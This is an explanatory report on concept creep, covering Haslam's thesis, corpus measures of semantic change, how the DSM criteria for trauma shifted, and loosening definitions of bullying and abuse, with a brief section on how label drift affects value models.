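# Concept creep and the historical drift of harm concepts

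## What concept creep is and how a change of meaning is measured

Concept creep is the gradual widening of harm-related concepts, such as bullying, abuse, trauma and prejudice. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, named it in 2016. He argued that over several decades psychologists had come to apply these concepts to more kinds of conduct and experience, and to milder ones.

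Many employers would now class it as bullying if a man mocked a colleague's work in front of their whole team and she went home humiliated, even if the two held the same rank, he meant it as a joke and he never did it again. *Bullying in the workplace*, guidance from Essex County Council in England, defines bullying to include insulting behaviour that humiliates a person, even in "a one-off incident". When research on bullying began in the 1970s, psychologists meant something much narrower. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) summarises the early sense as aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The joke meets none of these criteria. Some current definitions remain narrower than the council's, such as the one in the Workplace Bullying Institute's *The WBI definition of Workplace Bullying*, which covers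 only repeated mistreatment.

### Haslam's thesis and the two directions of creep

Haslam's *Concept Creep* (2016) examined six negative concepts used in psychology: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He argued that the extension of each concept, meaning the set of cases it applies to, had grown by adding new cases to the old ones. In 1993 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then a US senator for New York, had complained that Americans, faced with rising crime, had begun to treat as normal what they would once have found pathological. Haslam saw psychologists doing the reverse, so that fewer things counted as normal.

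Haslam distinguished two directions of growth. Horizontal creep happens when a concept comes to cover a new kind of case. He gives the example of "refugee", which once applied only to people displaced by conflict and now also applies to people fleeing environmental catastrophe. Vertical creep happens when a concept comes to cover milder cases of the same kind, as when psychiatrists loosen the criteria for a disorder so that less disabling forms qualify.

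The concept of addiction has expanded both horizontally and vertically. Long extracts from Haslam's paper, reprinted by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016), trace the word from the first half of the twentieth century, when it meant bodily dependence on a drug. The addicted person needed more and more of the substance for the same effect (tolerance) and felt ill without it (withdrawal). Psychologists later proposed addictions to gambling and the Internet, which involve no substance, and this is horizontal creep. Some writers then added "soft" addictions, persistent habits that cause some loss of money, time or intimacy without the sense of powerlessness and compulsion, and this is vertical creep.

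The other concepts went through similar changes. The concept of mental disorder broadened as successive editions of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, added new kinds of problems, such as sleep and eating problems, and milder conditions, such as cyclothymia, a less impairing relative of bipolar disorder. Trauma once meant a physical injury to the brain and came to include injuries to the mind. Abuse came to include emotional mistreatment and neglect, and prejudice came to include unease and unconscious associations as well as open hostility.

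Haslam attributed concept creep mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm, which he linked to a liberal moral agenda. He judged its effects to be mixed. Wider concepts let people recognise suffering that others had ignored, but they may also lead people to see pathology in everyday experience. Haidt was more alarmed, and thought Haslam's paper explained why the range of acceptable speech on American campuses was narrowing. Widening concepts may not be only a liberal tendency, however. The philosopher Eve Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, points out that conservatives often favour wide uses of "censorship" and "cancelling", while progressives complain that people use these words too loosely.

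### Facts, thresholds and criteria

A word can stay the same while the facts it describes, the severity it requires or its other criteria change. Suppose that a school recorded 20 cases of bullying in 1980 and 60 in 2010 (the figures are invented). Pupils may have bullied one another three times as often. Or teachers may have lowered the threshold of severity, so that they recorded name-calling they would once have considered too mild, although pupils behaved just as before. Or the school may have changed its criteria, the features that a case must have, for instance by no longer asking whether the act had happened before. Any of these changes could produce the same rise in recorded cases.

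Haslam counted both lowering a threshold and relaxing a criterion as routes to vertical creep, but they work differently. Lowering a threshold on a scale lets in the cases just below it. A criterion is a yes-or-no test, and dropping it can let in cases from anywhere on the scale. If bullying no longer has to be repeated, for example, the concept includes a single savage beating as well as a single rude remark. Dropping a criterion can also produce horizontal creep, as when bullying no longer has to involve children and so can occur in an office. Haslam classed the loss of the intention requirement in workplace bullying as vertical creep, but it could also be called horizontal, on the view that hurting someone by accident is a different kind of act from hurting them on purpose, so the two directions are not always easy to separate.

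Changes in the world can also change a concept. Haslam and his co-authors raise the possibility that rates of violence fell in the West and that people then stretched the old words to cover lesser threats. The introduction to *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular readings of the same trends, safer lives and growing attention to harm. One, common on the political left, is that societies are at last dealing with conduct they used to ignore. The other, common on the right, is that people have become fragile. *An analysis of workplace bullying in the UK*, which draws on interviews with bullied men and women, asks whether workplace bullying is a new problem or a new interpretation of an existing one. According to the Workplace Bullying Institute, the activist Andrea Adams coined the phrase "workplace bullying" in 1992, though there was presumably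 cruelty in offices before then.

Counting how often people use a word does not show whether its meaning has changed. The word "bullying" would be likely to appear more often per million words if bullying had become more common, if the threshold for calling something bullying had dropped, if the criteria had loosened, or if only journalists' interest in the subject had grown.

*From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) examined twenty editions of ICWSM, a conference for research on the web and social media, and found words to do with harm or unreliable information in 6.2% of the earliest contributions and 38.1% of the latest. The median abstract had also grown from 113 words to 190, which gives such words more chances to appear. When the researchers counted only the first 100 words of each abstract, the latest figure was still 31.0%. They also checked whether early writers had described harm in words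 that have since gone out of use, but adding "trolling", "flaming" and "vandalism" to the search list left the early figure at 6.2%. This vocabulary did become more common, but the counts don't show whether the field had found new harms or had begun to describe old topics as harms. The researchers concluded that telling changed terminology from changed framing would require separate coding for each period.

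### From dated texts to numbers

Haslam's evidence in 2016 was a close reading of definitions. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, wrote that nobody had tested the core claim, that the meanings of harm words had systematically broadened in psychological writing. They tested it on a corpus (a large dated collection of texts) of 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals, about 133 million words, published between 1930 and 2019. They excluded everything before 1970 because the early years contained too little text. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, used the same corpus and added a second one of about 500 million words from American books, magazines, newspapers, television and recorded speech. Researchers can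 use the second corpus to check whether a change among psychologists also occurred outside psychology.

The work on breadth begins with sentences. Semantic breadth is a measure of how varied the contexts are in which a word appears, and it stands in for horizontal creep. Baes and her co-authors divided their texts into five-year intervals, drew up to 50 sentences containing the target word from each, and repeated the draw ten times so that one odd sample would not decide the result. They then passed every sentence through a language model that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar content get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two arrows *a* and *b* depends on the angle between them:

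cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls towards 0 as they turn away from each other. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and breadth is the average of that distance over all pairs of sentences in the interval:

breadth = average of [1 − cos(*a*, *b*)] over all pairs

Fifty sentences make 1,225 pairs, so this example uses only three sentences from each period. The sentences and figures are invented. The early sentences are "Older boys bullied him in the playground every week", "The bullying of younger pupils went on all term" and "A gang bullied smaller children after school". The model gives the three pairs similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the breadth is their average, 0.2. The later sentences are "She bullied a classmate at the bus stop", "The nurse accused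 her manager of bullying" and "Strangers joined in the bullying under his video". Their similarities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the breadth is 0.5. In the later period, writers use the word in more varied contexts, as one would expect from horizontal creep.

The 2019 study made each sentence's arrow in an older way, by averaging the lists of numbers for the words around the target. It reported the average similarity itself, so a falling line in its charts means a widening concept. It found that addiction, bullying and harassment had broadened since the 1990s, trauma had stayed about as broad, and prejudice had narrowed a little.

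A breadth score alone, however, does not show how a word's use has changed. *SynFlow* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for this kind of research, criticises embedding-based methods in general because they can indicate that a word has changed without revealing which aspects of its use account for the change. Vylomova and her co-authors addressed this problem by also listing the words whose embeddings were closest to each target in each decade. Near "addiction" they found "drug" and "narcotic" in the 1980s and "gaming", "internet" and "smartphone" in the 2010s, which a reader can recognise as Haslam's horizontal creep without any statistics. Another remedy is to sort a word's uses before measuring them. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), an overview of the field, contrasts studies that pool all of a word's occurrences in a period with studies that first cluster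 them into separate senses. A cluster of sentences set in offices that appears only after 1990, for example, would reveal more about the change than a shift in one average.

Vertical creep has to be measured differently, because a mild insult and a beating may both be described in the same setting, such as a playground. The usual approach is to measure intensity, the emotional strength of the words around a term. It relies on published ratings of 13,915 English words, for which 1,827 people in the United States rated how they felt while reading each word, on scales from 1 to 9. One scale ran from unhappy to happy (valence) and another from calm to agitated (arousal). Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, in *The semantic inflation of “trauma” in psychology*, developed a way to turn these ratings into a yearly index, and Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’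 been normalized or pathologized?*, applied it to two more words. They collected every word within five places of the target, reversed its valence score so that unhappy words scored high, and added its arousal score to give each neighbour a severity score between 2 and 18. The index for a year is the average score of all neighbours found that year, with repeated words counted each time.

Suppose, again with invented ratings, that "beating" scores 14 and "remark" scores 8. If "beating" appears near "abuse" three times in a year and "remark" once, the index is (3 × 14 + 8) / 4, or 12.5. If the counts later reverse, it falls to 9.5. Vertical creep is expected to lower the index in this way.

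In their 2024 paper, Baes and her co-authors used only the arousal ratings to measure intensity and kept valence as a separate measure. They also tried a more direct index, counting how often one of eleven strengthening adjectives, such as "severe", "serious" or "major", came directly before "mental illness". If writers increasingly feel the need to specify that an illness is severe, the phrase on its own has probably weakened. But a hospital that started treating more severe cases would also use these adjectives more often.

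Salience, the simplest of the measures, is the number of times a word occurs in a year divided by the total number of words in that year's texts. The objections to counting apply to it in full. In the 2019 study, for example, "trauma" had the steepest rise in frequency of the five words studied, but its breadth hardly changed. Researchers still report salience. The paper presenting *DHPLT* (2026), a set of dated corpora in many languages, describes frequency as one of the earliest signs that a word's use is changing, and recommends the counts as a control because frequency can distort other measures of change. Rising frequency may also cause a word's meaning to change. In the trauma study, the word's drift into milder contexts appeared to be linked to its growing use.

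All of these measures come from written text, which reflects both what happens and how broadly people apply a concept. If serious assaults became rarer and minor ones did not, the words around "assault" would grow milder even if everyone applied the concept exactly as before. The measures have other weaknesses too. In the 2024 study, even "perception", a neutral word included for comparison, broadened. Separating a change in the concept from a change in events requires applying the old and new standards to the same cases. Haslam and his 2021 co-authors describe a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, that did this for psychiatric diagnosis, using studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM. It found no general loosening, although some diagnoses, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly expanded.

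On Kitsik's definition, a concept has inflated when people are inclined to use the term for a wider variety of problems and also accept such uses from others as appropriate. A corpus shows how people use a term, but usually not whether readers accept that use. Researchers have to present people with cases and ask them to find out.

### Value models and the date of their data

A value model is a machine-learning model trained to predict or apply human judgments of what is good, bad or harmful. Its developers collect examples, such as online comments, ask people to label each one as abusive or acceptable, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels, including labels on comments it did not see in training. Hate-speech filters work this way, as do the models that score a chatbot's draft answers during its training. Nobody has to define abuse first. Some argue from this that values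 are no harder to learn than perceptual concepts, which people apply mainly by how a thing looks, sounds or feels. A model can learn to recognise blue from labelled pictures although few people could define blue, and on this view it can learn cruelty from labelled cases in much the same way.

The comparison assumes that the people who supply the labels mean roughly the same thing by them. Suppose that one group of labellers follows the researchers' definition of bullying from the 1970s, another follows the Essex guidance, and both judge the joke at the meeting. A model trained on the first group's labels learns that the joke is not bullying, a model trained on the second group's labels learns that it is, and each is accurate when judged against its own labels. If the use of "bullying" shifts a good deal in fifty years while the use of "blue" hardly shifts, then what a model learns to call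 bullying depends on the date of its data. Adding more data from both periods would not solve this, because a model trained on the mixture could learn a boundary between the two that neither group had drawn.

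## Trauma in diagnosis and in everyday text

Few people write down what they count as bullying or prejudice, so researchers usually have to infer an earlier decade's standard from how people used the words. For trauma, they can also consult the official rule that the American Psychiatric Association has published since 1980 for which events can lead to a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which a person keeps reliving a terrible event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. The association has rewritten the rule several times, so researchers can check whether the same event would qualify under each version.

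### From wound to figure of speech

The word "trauma" comes from the Greek for wound. In a May 2026 essay published by The New Indian Express, Haslam dates its use for bodily injury to 1684 and for psychological injury to the late nineteenth century. The American philosopher William James wrote in 1894 of "psychic traumata", which he likened to thorns in the spirit. A looser sense, covering suffering or bad events in general, emerged in the 1970s.

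Railway accidents did much to extend the idea of injury from the body to the mind. McFarlane and Kilpatrick (2021), in *Historical Roots of the PTSD Construct*, describe how British surgeons argued over passengers who stayed weak and fearful after collisions, often with compensation at stake. John Erichsen blamed a concussion of the spine. Herbert Page, surgeon to the London and North Western Railway, replied in 1883 that fright alone could cause such symptoms. In 1889 the German physician Hermann Oppenheim coined the term "traumatic neurosis", though he attributed the condition to tiny changes in the nervous system. The word "trauma" had begun to cover psychological suffering before doctors agreed on whether the injury was physical.

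The idea then widened unevenly. According to Haslam, "trauma" meant only physical injury in the first edition of the DSM, published in 1952. That edition did include "gross stress reaction", a diagnosis for short-lived responses to extreme events, but the second edition dropped it in 1968, according to *History of Psychotraumatology*. Psychiatrists before 1980 expected a normal reaction to terror to pass. They attributed lasting symptoms to heredity, early experiences or an existing disorder, as Jones and Wessely (2007) note in *A paradigm shift in the conceptualization of psychological trauma*. American psychiatry's official diagnoses therefore gave less room to psychological trauma in 1968 than in 1952, and the growth since 1980 started from an unusually low point.

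### The manual's event rule, 1980 to 2022

| Edition | Operative words | What it let in | What it kept or took out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (DSM-III) | a "recognizable stressor" that would distress "almost everyone" | combat, rape, torture, natural disaster | ordinary bereavement, marital conflict, chronic illness |
| 1987 (DSM-III-R) | "outside the range of usual human experience" | violence seen by a witness, grave harm to someone close | everyday misfortunes, as before |
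| 1994 (DSM-IV) | "experienced, witnessed, or was confronted with" death, serious injury or a threat to "physical integrity" | common events, and learning of threats to others | events met without "intense fear, helplessness, or horror" |
| 2013 (DSM-5) | "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence" | sexual violence by name, repeated exposure to gruesome details at work, people who felt no fear | relatives' natural deaths, most illnesses, news and films |
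| 2022 (DSM-5-TR) | adult rule unchanged | | |

Suppose a woman learns by telephone that her apparently healthy father has died of a heart attack, and for months she has nightmares about the call and cannot bear to use the phone. Under the 1980 rule this counts as bereavement, so she cannot be diagnosed with PTSD however ill she is. Under the 1994 rule the sudden death of someone close qualifies if she reacted with horror or helplessness. Under the 2013 rule it no longer qualifies, because a relative's death has to be violent or accidental.

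The psychiatrists who wrote the 1980 rule for diagnosing PTSD assumed that only a limited set of extraordinary events could cause it, as the Harvard psychologist Richard McNally explains in *Can we salvage the concept of psychological trauma?* (2010). The 1980 text described these events as outside usual human experience, and the 1987 revision moved that phrase into the criterion itself. The phrase was gone by 1994 because, according to the review *Treating PTSD*, events that could cause the disorder had turned out to be fairly common. This change hardly lowered the standard, since rape was no less severe after surveys showed how many women had experienced it.

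McNally also gives a more practical motive. Some American patients had all the symptoms, but the event they had experienced did not qualify for the diagnosis, and clinicians worried that insurers would not pay for treatment without it.

The words "confronted with" broadened the 1994 DSM-IV definition of trauma the most, because they did not specify whether a person had to be present. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers counted people who had watched the news as exposed. In *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*, Pai, Suris and North (2017) report a resulting estimate that 4% of the US population, some 11 million people, had probable PTSD from the attacks. But DSM-IV was stricter than earlier editions about the person's reaction, which had to include intense fear, helplessness or horror.

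In 2013 the association tightened the rule to require that witnesses see the event "in person". Images no longer counted unless a person viewed them for work, as a police officer viewing evidence of child abuse might. Terminal cancer and ordinary heart attacks stopped counting, while waking up during surgery still did. Dean Kilpatrick and colleagues, cited by Pai and her co-authors, compared the 1994 criteria for PTSD with the proposed new ones. Among people who met only the 1994 criteria, 60% failed the new ones because their only qualifying events were nonviolent deaths.

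The tightening was only partial. *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD* treats the same edition as an expansion, because it named sexual violence and dropped the requirement of fear. That requirement had excluded soldiers in particular, some of whom had every symptom but had not been afraid at the time. On balance, the new criteria narrowed the diagnosis slightly. Kilpatrick and his colleagues surveyed 2,953 American adults, and all their estimates of how common PTSD was were slightly lower under the new criteria than under the old. Part of that fall is due to changes in the list of symptoms, which the association revised at the same time.

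So the drift of a harm concept can reverse, at least where someone has the authority to reverse it. McNally had argued that a person should have to be at the scene, and Robert Spitzer, who chaired the work on the 1980 edition, had also objected to the wider definition. The association's committee could act on such objections by rewriting a sentence, but nobody can change how people use the word "trauma" in conversation that way.

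Surveys of trauma exposure are a poor guide to how broadly a diagnostic standard defines trauma. In south-eastern Michigan, 89.6% of adults had been exposed by the 1994 standard, and Baes and colleagues cite the same research for a 22% rise in estimated exposure over the 1980 standard. Kilpatrick's survey put exposure under the 2013 standard, which one would expect to lower the figure, at 89.7%, while another national survey, quoted in Drug War Facts' *Prevalence of DMS-5 Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in the United States*, put it at 68.6%. These two surveys used the same standard but differ by 21 percentage points, about as much as the increase attributed to the earlier widening. Which events a survey asks about, and how it asks, can affect the estimate as much as the standard does.

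### What happened to the word in psychology and beyond

The manual sets the criteria for a diagnosis, but psychologists also use "trauma" in thousands of papers that don't involve diagnosis. Baes, Vylomova, Zyphur and Haslam examined this wider use in 2023. They took the 825,628 abstracts in the psychology corpus that dated from 1970 to 2017. "Trauma" appeared 25,382 times in these abstracts, and they scored the words around it on the severity scale described earlier. "Murder" scores 13.76 on this scale, "war" 13.04 and "calm" 3.78. The analysis begins in 1974 because few rated words appeared near "trauma" in the first years.

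The average severity fell, but not by much. The standardised coefficient for year was −0.30, meaning that severity fell by 0.30 standard deviations for every standard deviation increase in year (about 13 years). The fitted line therefore drops by about one standard deviation of the yearly scores over the whole period. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.60 to −0.003, so the data only just exclude no change, and the trend accounted for about 7% of the variation between years. The decline was clearer when the researchers kept only nouns, which they considered more likely to name the traumatic event. The coefficient was then −0.37, and the trend accounted for 12% of the variation.

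Even the nouns are an imperfect guide to events, because they include words like "therapy" and "recovery". If psychologists wrote more about treating trauma, the words around it would become gentler even if the events had not changed. Baes and her co-authors suggest that human raters could pick out the words that name events. Until somebody does this, the result is consistent with vertical creep but does not establish it.

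The 2023 study did not measure breadth and relied instead on the 2019 study by Vylomova and colleagues. It describes that study as showing that "trauma" came to be used in more varied contexts between the 1980s and the 2010s, as the word moved away from "physical" and towards "psychological", "stress" and "sexual". But the 2019 study also found that the word's breadth had been about level since the 1990s. Together, these findings suggest that most of the broadening in psychology happened in the years just after PTSD entered the manual.

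Haslam had proposed in 2016 that a successful concept spreads because it attracts attention. A psychologist who studies job loss, for example, might notice that trauma research fills journals and conferences, and start to describe losing a job as traumatic. If Haslam is right, a rise in salience should come before a fall in severity. Baes and her co-authors tested this with a method from econometrics. They predicted each year's severity from severity in the previous six years, the calendar year, and how often psychologists had used "trauma" and related words in recent years. They could then check whether past frequency improved the prediction beyond what past severity and the calendar year provided.

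Frequent use of "trauma" tended to precede milder contexts, with a combined coefficient for past frequency of −0.83 for all words and −1.95 for nouns. Once the model for nouns included frequency, the calendar year no longer predicted anything. Economists call this Granger causality, a misleading name because it only establishes that one series helps to forecast another. After allowing for the lags, 35 years of data remained, and the two models contained nine and eleven predictors, which is a lot for so few observations. A computer had also chosen the number of lags that fitted best. A third factor could have driven both series. The new diagnosis of PTSD in 1980 brought in research money and patients, and either could have made the word more common first and its contexts milder a few years later.

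The frequency explanation has some other support. An earlier study by Haslam and others, which Baes and her co-authors cite, used the same method and also found that the rising frequency of "trauma" predicted its growing breadth. A 2021 review by Haslam and colleagues reported that the word had become more frequent and broader in a general American corpus too, though "somewhat less strikingly" than in psychology. Haslam's 2026 essay, also published as the University of Melbourne's *What is trauma?*, reports that the frequency of "trauma" rose sixfold in books over half a century and 25-fold in psychology articles. It also reports broadening in news and fiction between 1970 and the late 2010s. The steeper rise in psychology articles is more consistent with the word having spread outwards from psychology than with psychologists merely following a wider fashion, although it does not prove that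 the word spread this way.

### What people, clinicians and the manual count

Haslam reports that lay people count more events as traumas than the diagnostic manual does, including poor housing and harassment in the street. He also describes social media videos in which people call small embarrassments traumatic, such as sitting in chocolate without noticing. Many of these are jokes, which only work if the audience knows a stricter definition. Counting such posts at face value, in a corpus or with a classifier, would overstate how far the concept has widened.

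Symptom surveys also record which events people consider the worst they have lived through. *The Stressor Criterion for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Roberts, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 3,013 American nurses, all women. Of these, 2,299 had been through at least one event from each of three groups: events that met the 1980 rule, events that met only the 1987 and 1994 rules, and events that met no rule, such as divorce, miscarriage or serious money trouble. Only 30.1% picked an event from the first group as their worst, while 41.0% picked one from the second and 25.6% one from the third. The unexpected death of someone close was the event most often picked as worst by the women exposed to it, ahead of rape. The daughter in the earlier example had this kind of loss, and hers met the 1994 rule but not the 2013 one.

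A more recent paper, *Revisiting the exposure criterion for PTSD* (2026), used the COVID-19 pandemic to study the same problem. Among respondents whose most distressing event met the 2013 rule, 16.54% had probable PTSD, compared with 9.05% of those whose event did not. The overall rate was 9.74%, which implies that only about one respondent in eleven had named an event that met the rule.

Clinicians do not all keep to the manual either. McNally lists published reports of PTSD symptoms after the removal of a wisdom tooth, and of PTSD diagnosed after a routine birth and after exposure to rude sexual jokes at work. These are individual papers chosen by a critic, so they don't show what a typical clinician would accept. Psychiatrists in much of the world have also used a different manual, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Under its tenth edition, the event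 must be "exceptionally threatening or catastrophic" and likely to distress almost anyone, which is close to the American rule of 1980. In 2005, a clinician using this classification could have ruled out PTSD in a patient whom an American colleague would have diagnosed with it.

### Effects on people who hold a broad concept

A broad definition of trauma might change how people react to what happens to them. Someone who believes that trauma is common may conclude that a horrible afternoon has injured them, while someone who believes it is rare may not. This is difficult to test by measuring people's definitions and then exposing them to something upsetting. Haslam and his 2021 co-authors report that people with broad harm concepts tend to be more liberal, more empathic and more prone to negative emotion, but not younger. If anxious people hold broader concepts and also react more strongly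 to bad experiences, broad concepts and strong reactions will be correlated even if the concepts have no effect.

In *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020), Payton Jones and Richard McNally randomly assigned participants to tasks that encouraged either a narrow belief about trauma, limited to extreme events such as rape and warfare, or a broad one that included almost anything causing emotional distress. The participants then watched a short film clip involving a mutilated corpse. Those with broader beliefs about trauma reported more intense negative emotions and were more likely to call watching the clip a personal trauma.

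This comparison is between people with different beliefs, and some of those differences existed before the experiment. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups is a stronger test. Haslam's New Indian Express essay describes such a comparison, matching Jones and McNally's design, in which people induced to hold a broad definition had more distress and more intrusive thoughts after a confronting clip than people induced to hold a narrow one. He also cites a study in which people who already held broader concepts were more distressed by an upsetting clip. That agrees with the experiment, but the objection about anxious temperament still applies because those people were not assigned their concepts.

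It is unclear how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Participants who had just learnt a broad definition of trauma may have guessed what the researchers expected and reported more distress to match. A film clip is also a weak substitute for an assault or the death of a child, so a small rise in distress after a clip does not show that a broad concept slows recovery from such events. Haslam thinks it might, arguing that calling an experience a trauma suggests an injury that is permanent and beyond one's control, and that people who explain their troubles this way are more prone to depression.

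Other evidence points to a benefit. According to the 2021 review, people who hold broader concepts of mental illness are more favourable towards seeking help. In the study it describes, Asian Americans tended to hold narrower concepts than White Americans, which partly accounted for their less favourable attitudes to seeking help. The study concerned mental illness in general and measured attitudes, not visits to a doctor. Still, it suggests that a broad concept can make a person more upset by an event and also more likely to do something about it.

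### The dispute over widening

Those who argue for a wide concept of trauma rely largely on the failures of narrow ones. McFarlane and Kilpatrick cite a major American psychiatry textbook from 1976 in which incest was described as negligibly rare. Later research found that child abuse is common. Students trained on that book had no reason to ask their patients about it, and McFarlane and Kilpatrick think that generations of clinicians never heard the stories of millions of people. They credit writers and activists as much as scholars with getting PTSD into the diagnostic manual. McBain (2022), interviewing Haslam in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, links wider harm concepts to laws against emotional abuse and coercive control.

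Some researchers think the 2013 rule is still too narrow. *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* objects to its exclusion of news coverage, and cites a finding that media exposure to the Boston Marathon bombings was associated with higher acute stress than being there. A project blog at the University of Brighton argues that chronic poverty and exclusion traumatise people, as sudden violence does, and calls restoring them to the concept a political act. Many critics would take that phrase as confirming their suspicion that the concept is being widened for political reasons. Leaving poverty and exclusion out also has political consequences, because compensation and treatment can depend on the diagnosis.

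McNally's case against widening the definition of trauma is mainly scientific. He argues that if the same diagnosis covers torture and a bad joke, researchers will struggle to find a common mechanism behind the symptoms. The milder the event, the more a person's existing vulnerabilities must explain the symptoms, leaving little reason to define the diagnosis by an event. Therapists often treat PTSD by helping patients go back over the memory, and he worries that this may fail if the memory was never the main problem. He also fears that people will come to see normal distress as the start of a chronic illness.

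Broadening the word "trauma" can also harm the people worst affected, because survivors of rape or war may find that it no longer conveys much to a listener. Haslam asks whether calling both an insult and a punch "violence" makes the punch seem less serious, and Baes and her co-authors cite an experimental paper by Dakin and others titled *Broadened concepts of harm appear less serious*.

Roberts and her co-authors tested whether people who fall ill after milder events have the same condition as those who fall ill after more severe ones. Women whose worst event met no version of the rule were as likely to develop the symptoms of PTSD as women whose worst event met the 1980 rule (odds ratio 1.0, confidence interval 0.8 to 1.2). Women with PTSD from 1980-type events had about one more symptom on average than women with PTSD from events that met no version (11.8 against 10.9), and their symptoms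 more often lasted a year or longer. But the two groups did not differ in distress, impairment, later depression or unemployment. The researchers concluded that the association could widen the rule without much consequence for the understanding of the disorder, but the association narrowed it the following year.

The odds may be equal partly because each woman described her symptoms after the event she considered worst. A divorce that a woman ranks as the worst event of her life is probably an unusually bad one, so the result does not show that divorces in general do as much damage as assaults. In the 2026 study, probable PTSD was nearly twice as common after events that met the rule as after events that did not, and reached 61.32% after sexual violence, which suggests that severity does matter. Both studies found that the symptoms were much alike whatever the event. This is evidence against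 McNally's doubt that people who suffer after milder events are experiencing the same thing, but not against his point about causes, since two illnesses can share symptoms and still need different treatment. Roberts and her co-authors thought that patients distressed by divorce or financial crisis might benefit from therapies designed for trauma, but their study did not follow anyone through treatment.

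## How the criteria for bullying and abuse loosened

No organisation defines bullying in the way the American Psychiatric Association defines which events can lead to a diagnosis of PTSD, but researchers, employers and governments have written their own definitions. Comparing these in date order shows which criteria they kept and which they dropped. The earliest systematic definition came from Dan Olweus, a Norwegian psychologist who studied aggression among schoolchildren in the 1970s. According to The Conversation's *Do we claim bullying too often?*, he carefully distinguished bullying from other aggression between children. The behaviour had to be intentional and repeated, and the aggressor had to have more power than the victim.

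The Conversation's *Can you unintentionally bully someone?* quotes Olweus as saying that a bullied person is exposed "repeatedly and over time" to negative actions, and that the aggressor "intentionally inflicts, or attempts to inflict, injury or discomfort". The article credits other researchers with adding the criterion of power, although Olweus himself included it by 2013.

Olweus's criteria for bullying described one situation, in which a child faces a stronger aggressor again and again. Weekly fights between two evenly matched boys therefore did not count, and neither did a single beating, however bad, though Olweus did not think such acts were harmless.

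### The criteria that later definitions dropped

The age limit disappeared once people began to speak of bullying at work. In 2014 Acas, the public body that advises British employers and staff on disputes, described bullying as offensive, malicious or insulting behaviour and as a misuse of power that undermines or humiliates someone. This description, which appears in *Students' Perceptions and Experiences of Bullying*, mentions neither children nor repetition. Malice is only one item in the list, so a manager who insults someone without wishing them harm can apparently be bullying them.

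Also in 2014, the psychologists Volk, Dane and Marini defined bullying as "aggressive, goal-directed behaviour that harms another individual" where there is an imbalance of power. They dropped the requirement that the behaviour be repeated, and they replaced the intention to hurt with a goal of any kind. Their definition includes a popular girl who spreads a rumour about a classmate to protect her own place in a group of friends, without caring whether it hurts. Olweus's wording excludes her because she did not set out to injure anyone.

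Haslam and colleagues also describe how the concept of bullying was extended to shunning and online intimidation. Olweus's wording referred to negative actions, whereas shunning consists largely of not doing things, such as not inviting or answering someone. Online bullying doesn't require the two people to meet, and it makes repetition harder to judge. If a pupil posts one humiliating video and 300 classmates watch it, he has acted once, but his victim may feel humiliated many times.

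Whether bullying has to be intentional can matter a great deal to the person accused. Priti Patel, who kept her post as UK home secretary after reports of bullying, said in her defence that she had not meant to upset anyone. Olweus's definition requires intent, so that defence would succeed if it were true, but it would be irrelevant under a definition based only on the effect on the other person.

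Haslam and his co-authors report that "bullying" now also covers aggression towards equals and superiors. If the term no longer requires a power imbalance, repetition or intention, little remains to distinguish bullying from other hurtful behaviour, which was the distinction Olweus wanted to draw.

Whether an incident counts as bullying can depend on a single criterion. In an invented example, a popular boy of fourteen pulls down a shy classmate's trousers in a school corridor while his friends watch. He means to humiliate his classmate, succeeds, and never does anything like it again. The table shows whether this is bullying under Olweus's definition, the 2014 definition by Volk and his co-authors, and a 2004 definition by the psychologist Peter Smith, who described bullying as a systematic abuse of power.

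| Criterion | Olweus, 1970s | Smith, 2004 | Volk, Dane and Marini, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | must intend harm: met | aggression must be intentional: met | must pursue some goal: met |
| Power | target must be weaker: met | target must be unable to defend himself: met | power must be unequal: met |
| Repetition | required: not met | required: not met | not required |
| Verdict | not bullying | not bullying | bullying |

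Only the change to the repetition criterion affects whether behavior counts as bullying. That change came late, since Smith's definition was still as strict as Olweus's some thirty years later. Volk and his co-authors were proposing a definition, which other researchers did not have to accept.

All three definitions require a power imbalance, so they would have excluded the incident if the two boys had been equally strong and popular. The joke at the meeting described at the start of this report, which a man made once about a colleague of the same rank, does not meet even the 2014 academic definition unless he had some other kind of power over her. The guidance from Essex County Council does cover the joke, so definitions written for different purposes can disagree as much as those written decades apart.

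### Abuse in psychology and in law

In Haslam's account, psychologists at first used "abuse" mainly for physical and sexual abuse, typically of children. Including emotional abuse removed the requirement of physical contact. Including neglect removed the requirement that the abuser act, because parents can neglect a child by failing to feed or comfort them. Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, class the extension to neglect as horizontal creep, since failing to act is a different kind of conduct from hitting. This classification doesn't imply that neglect is less severe, and a starved child may be worse off than one who has been slapped by a parent.

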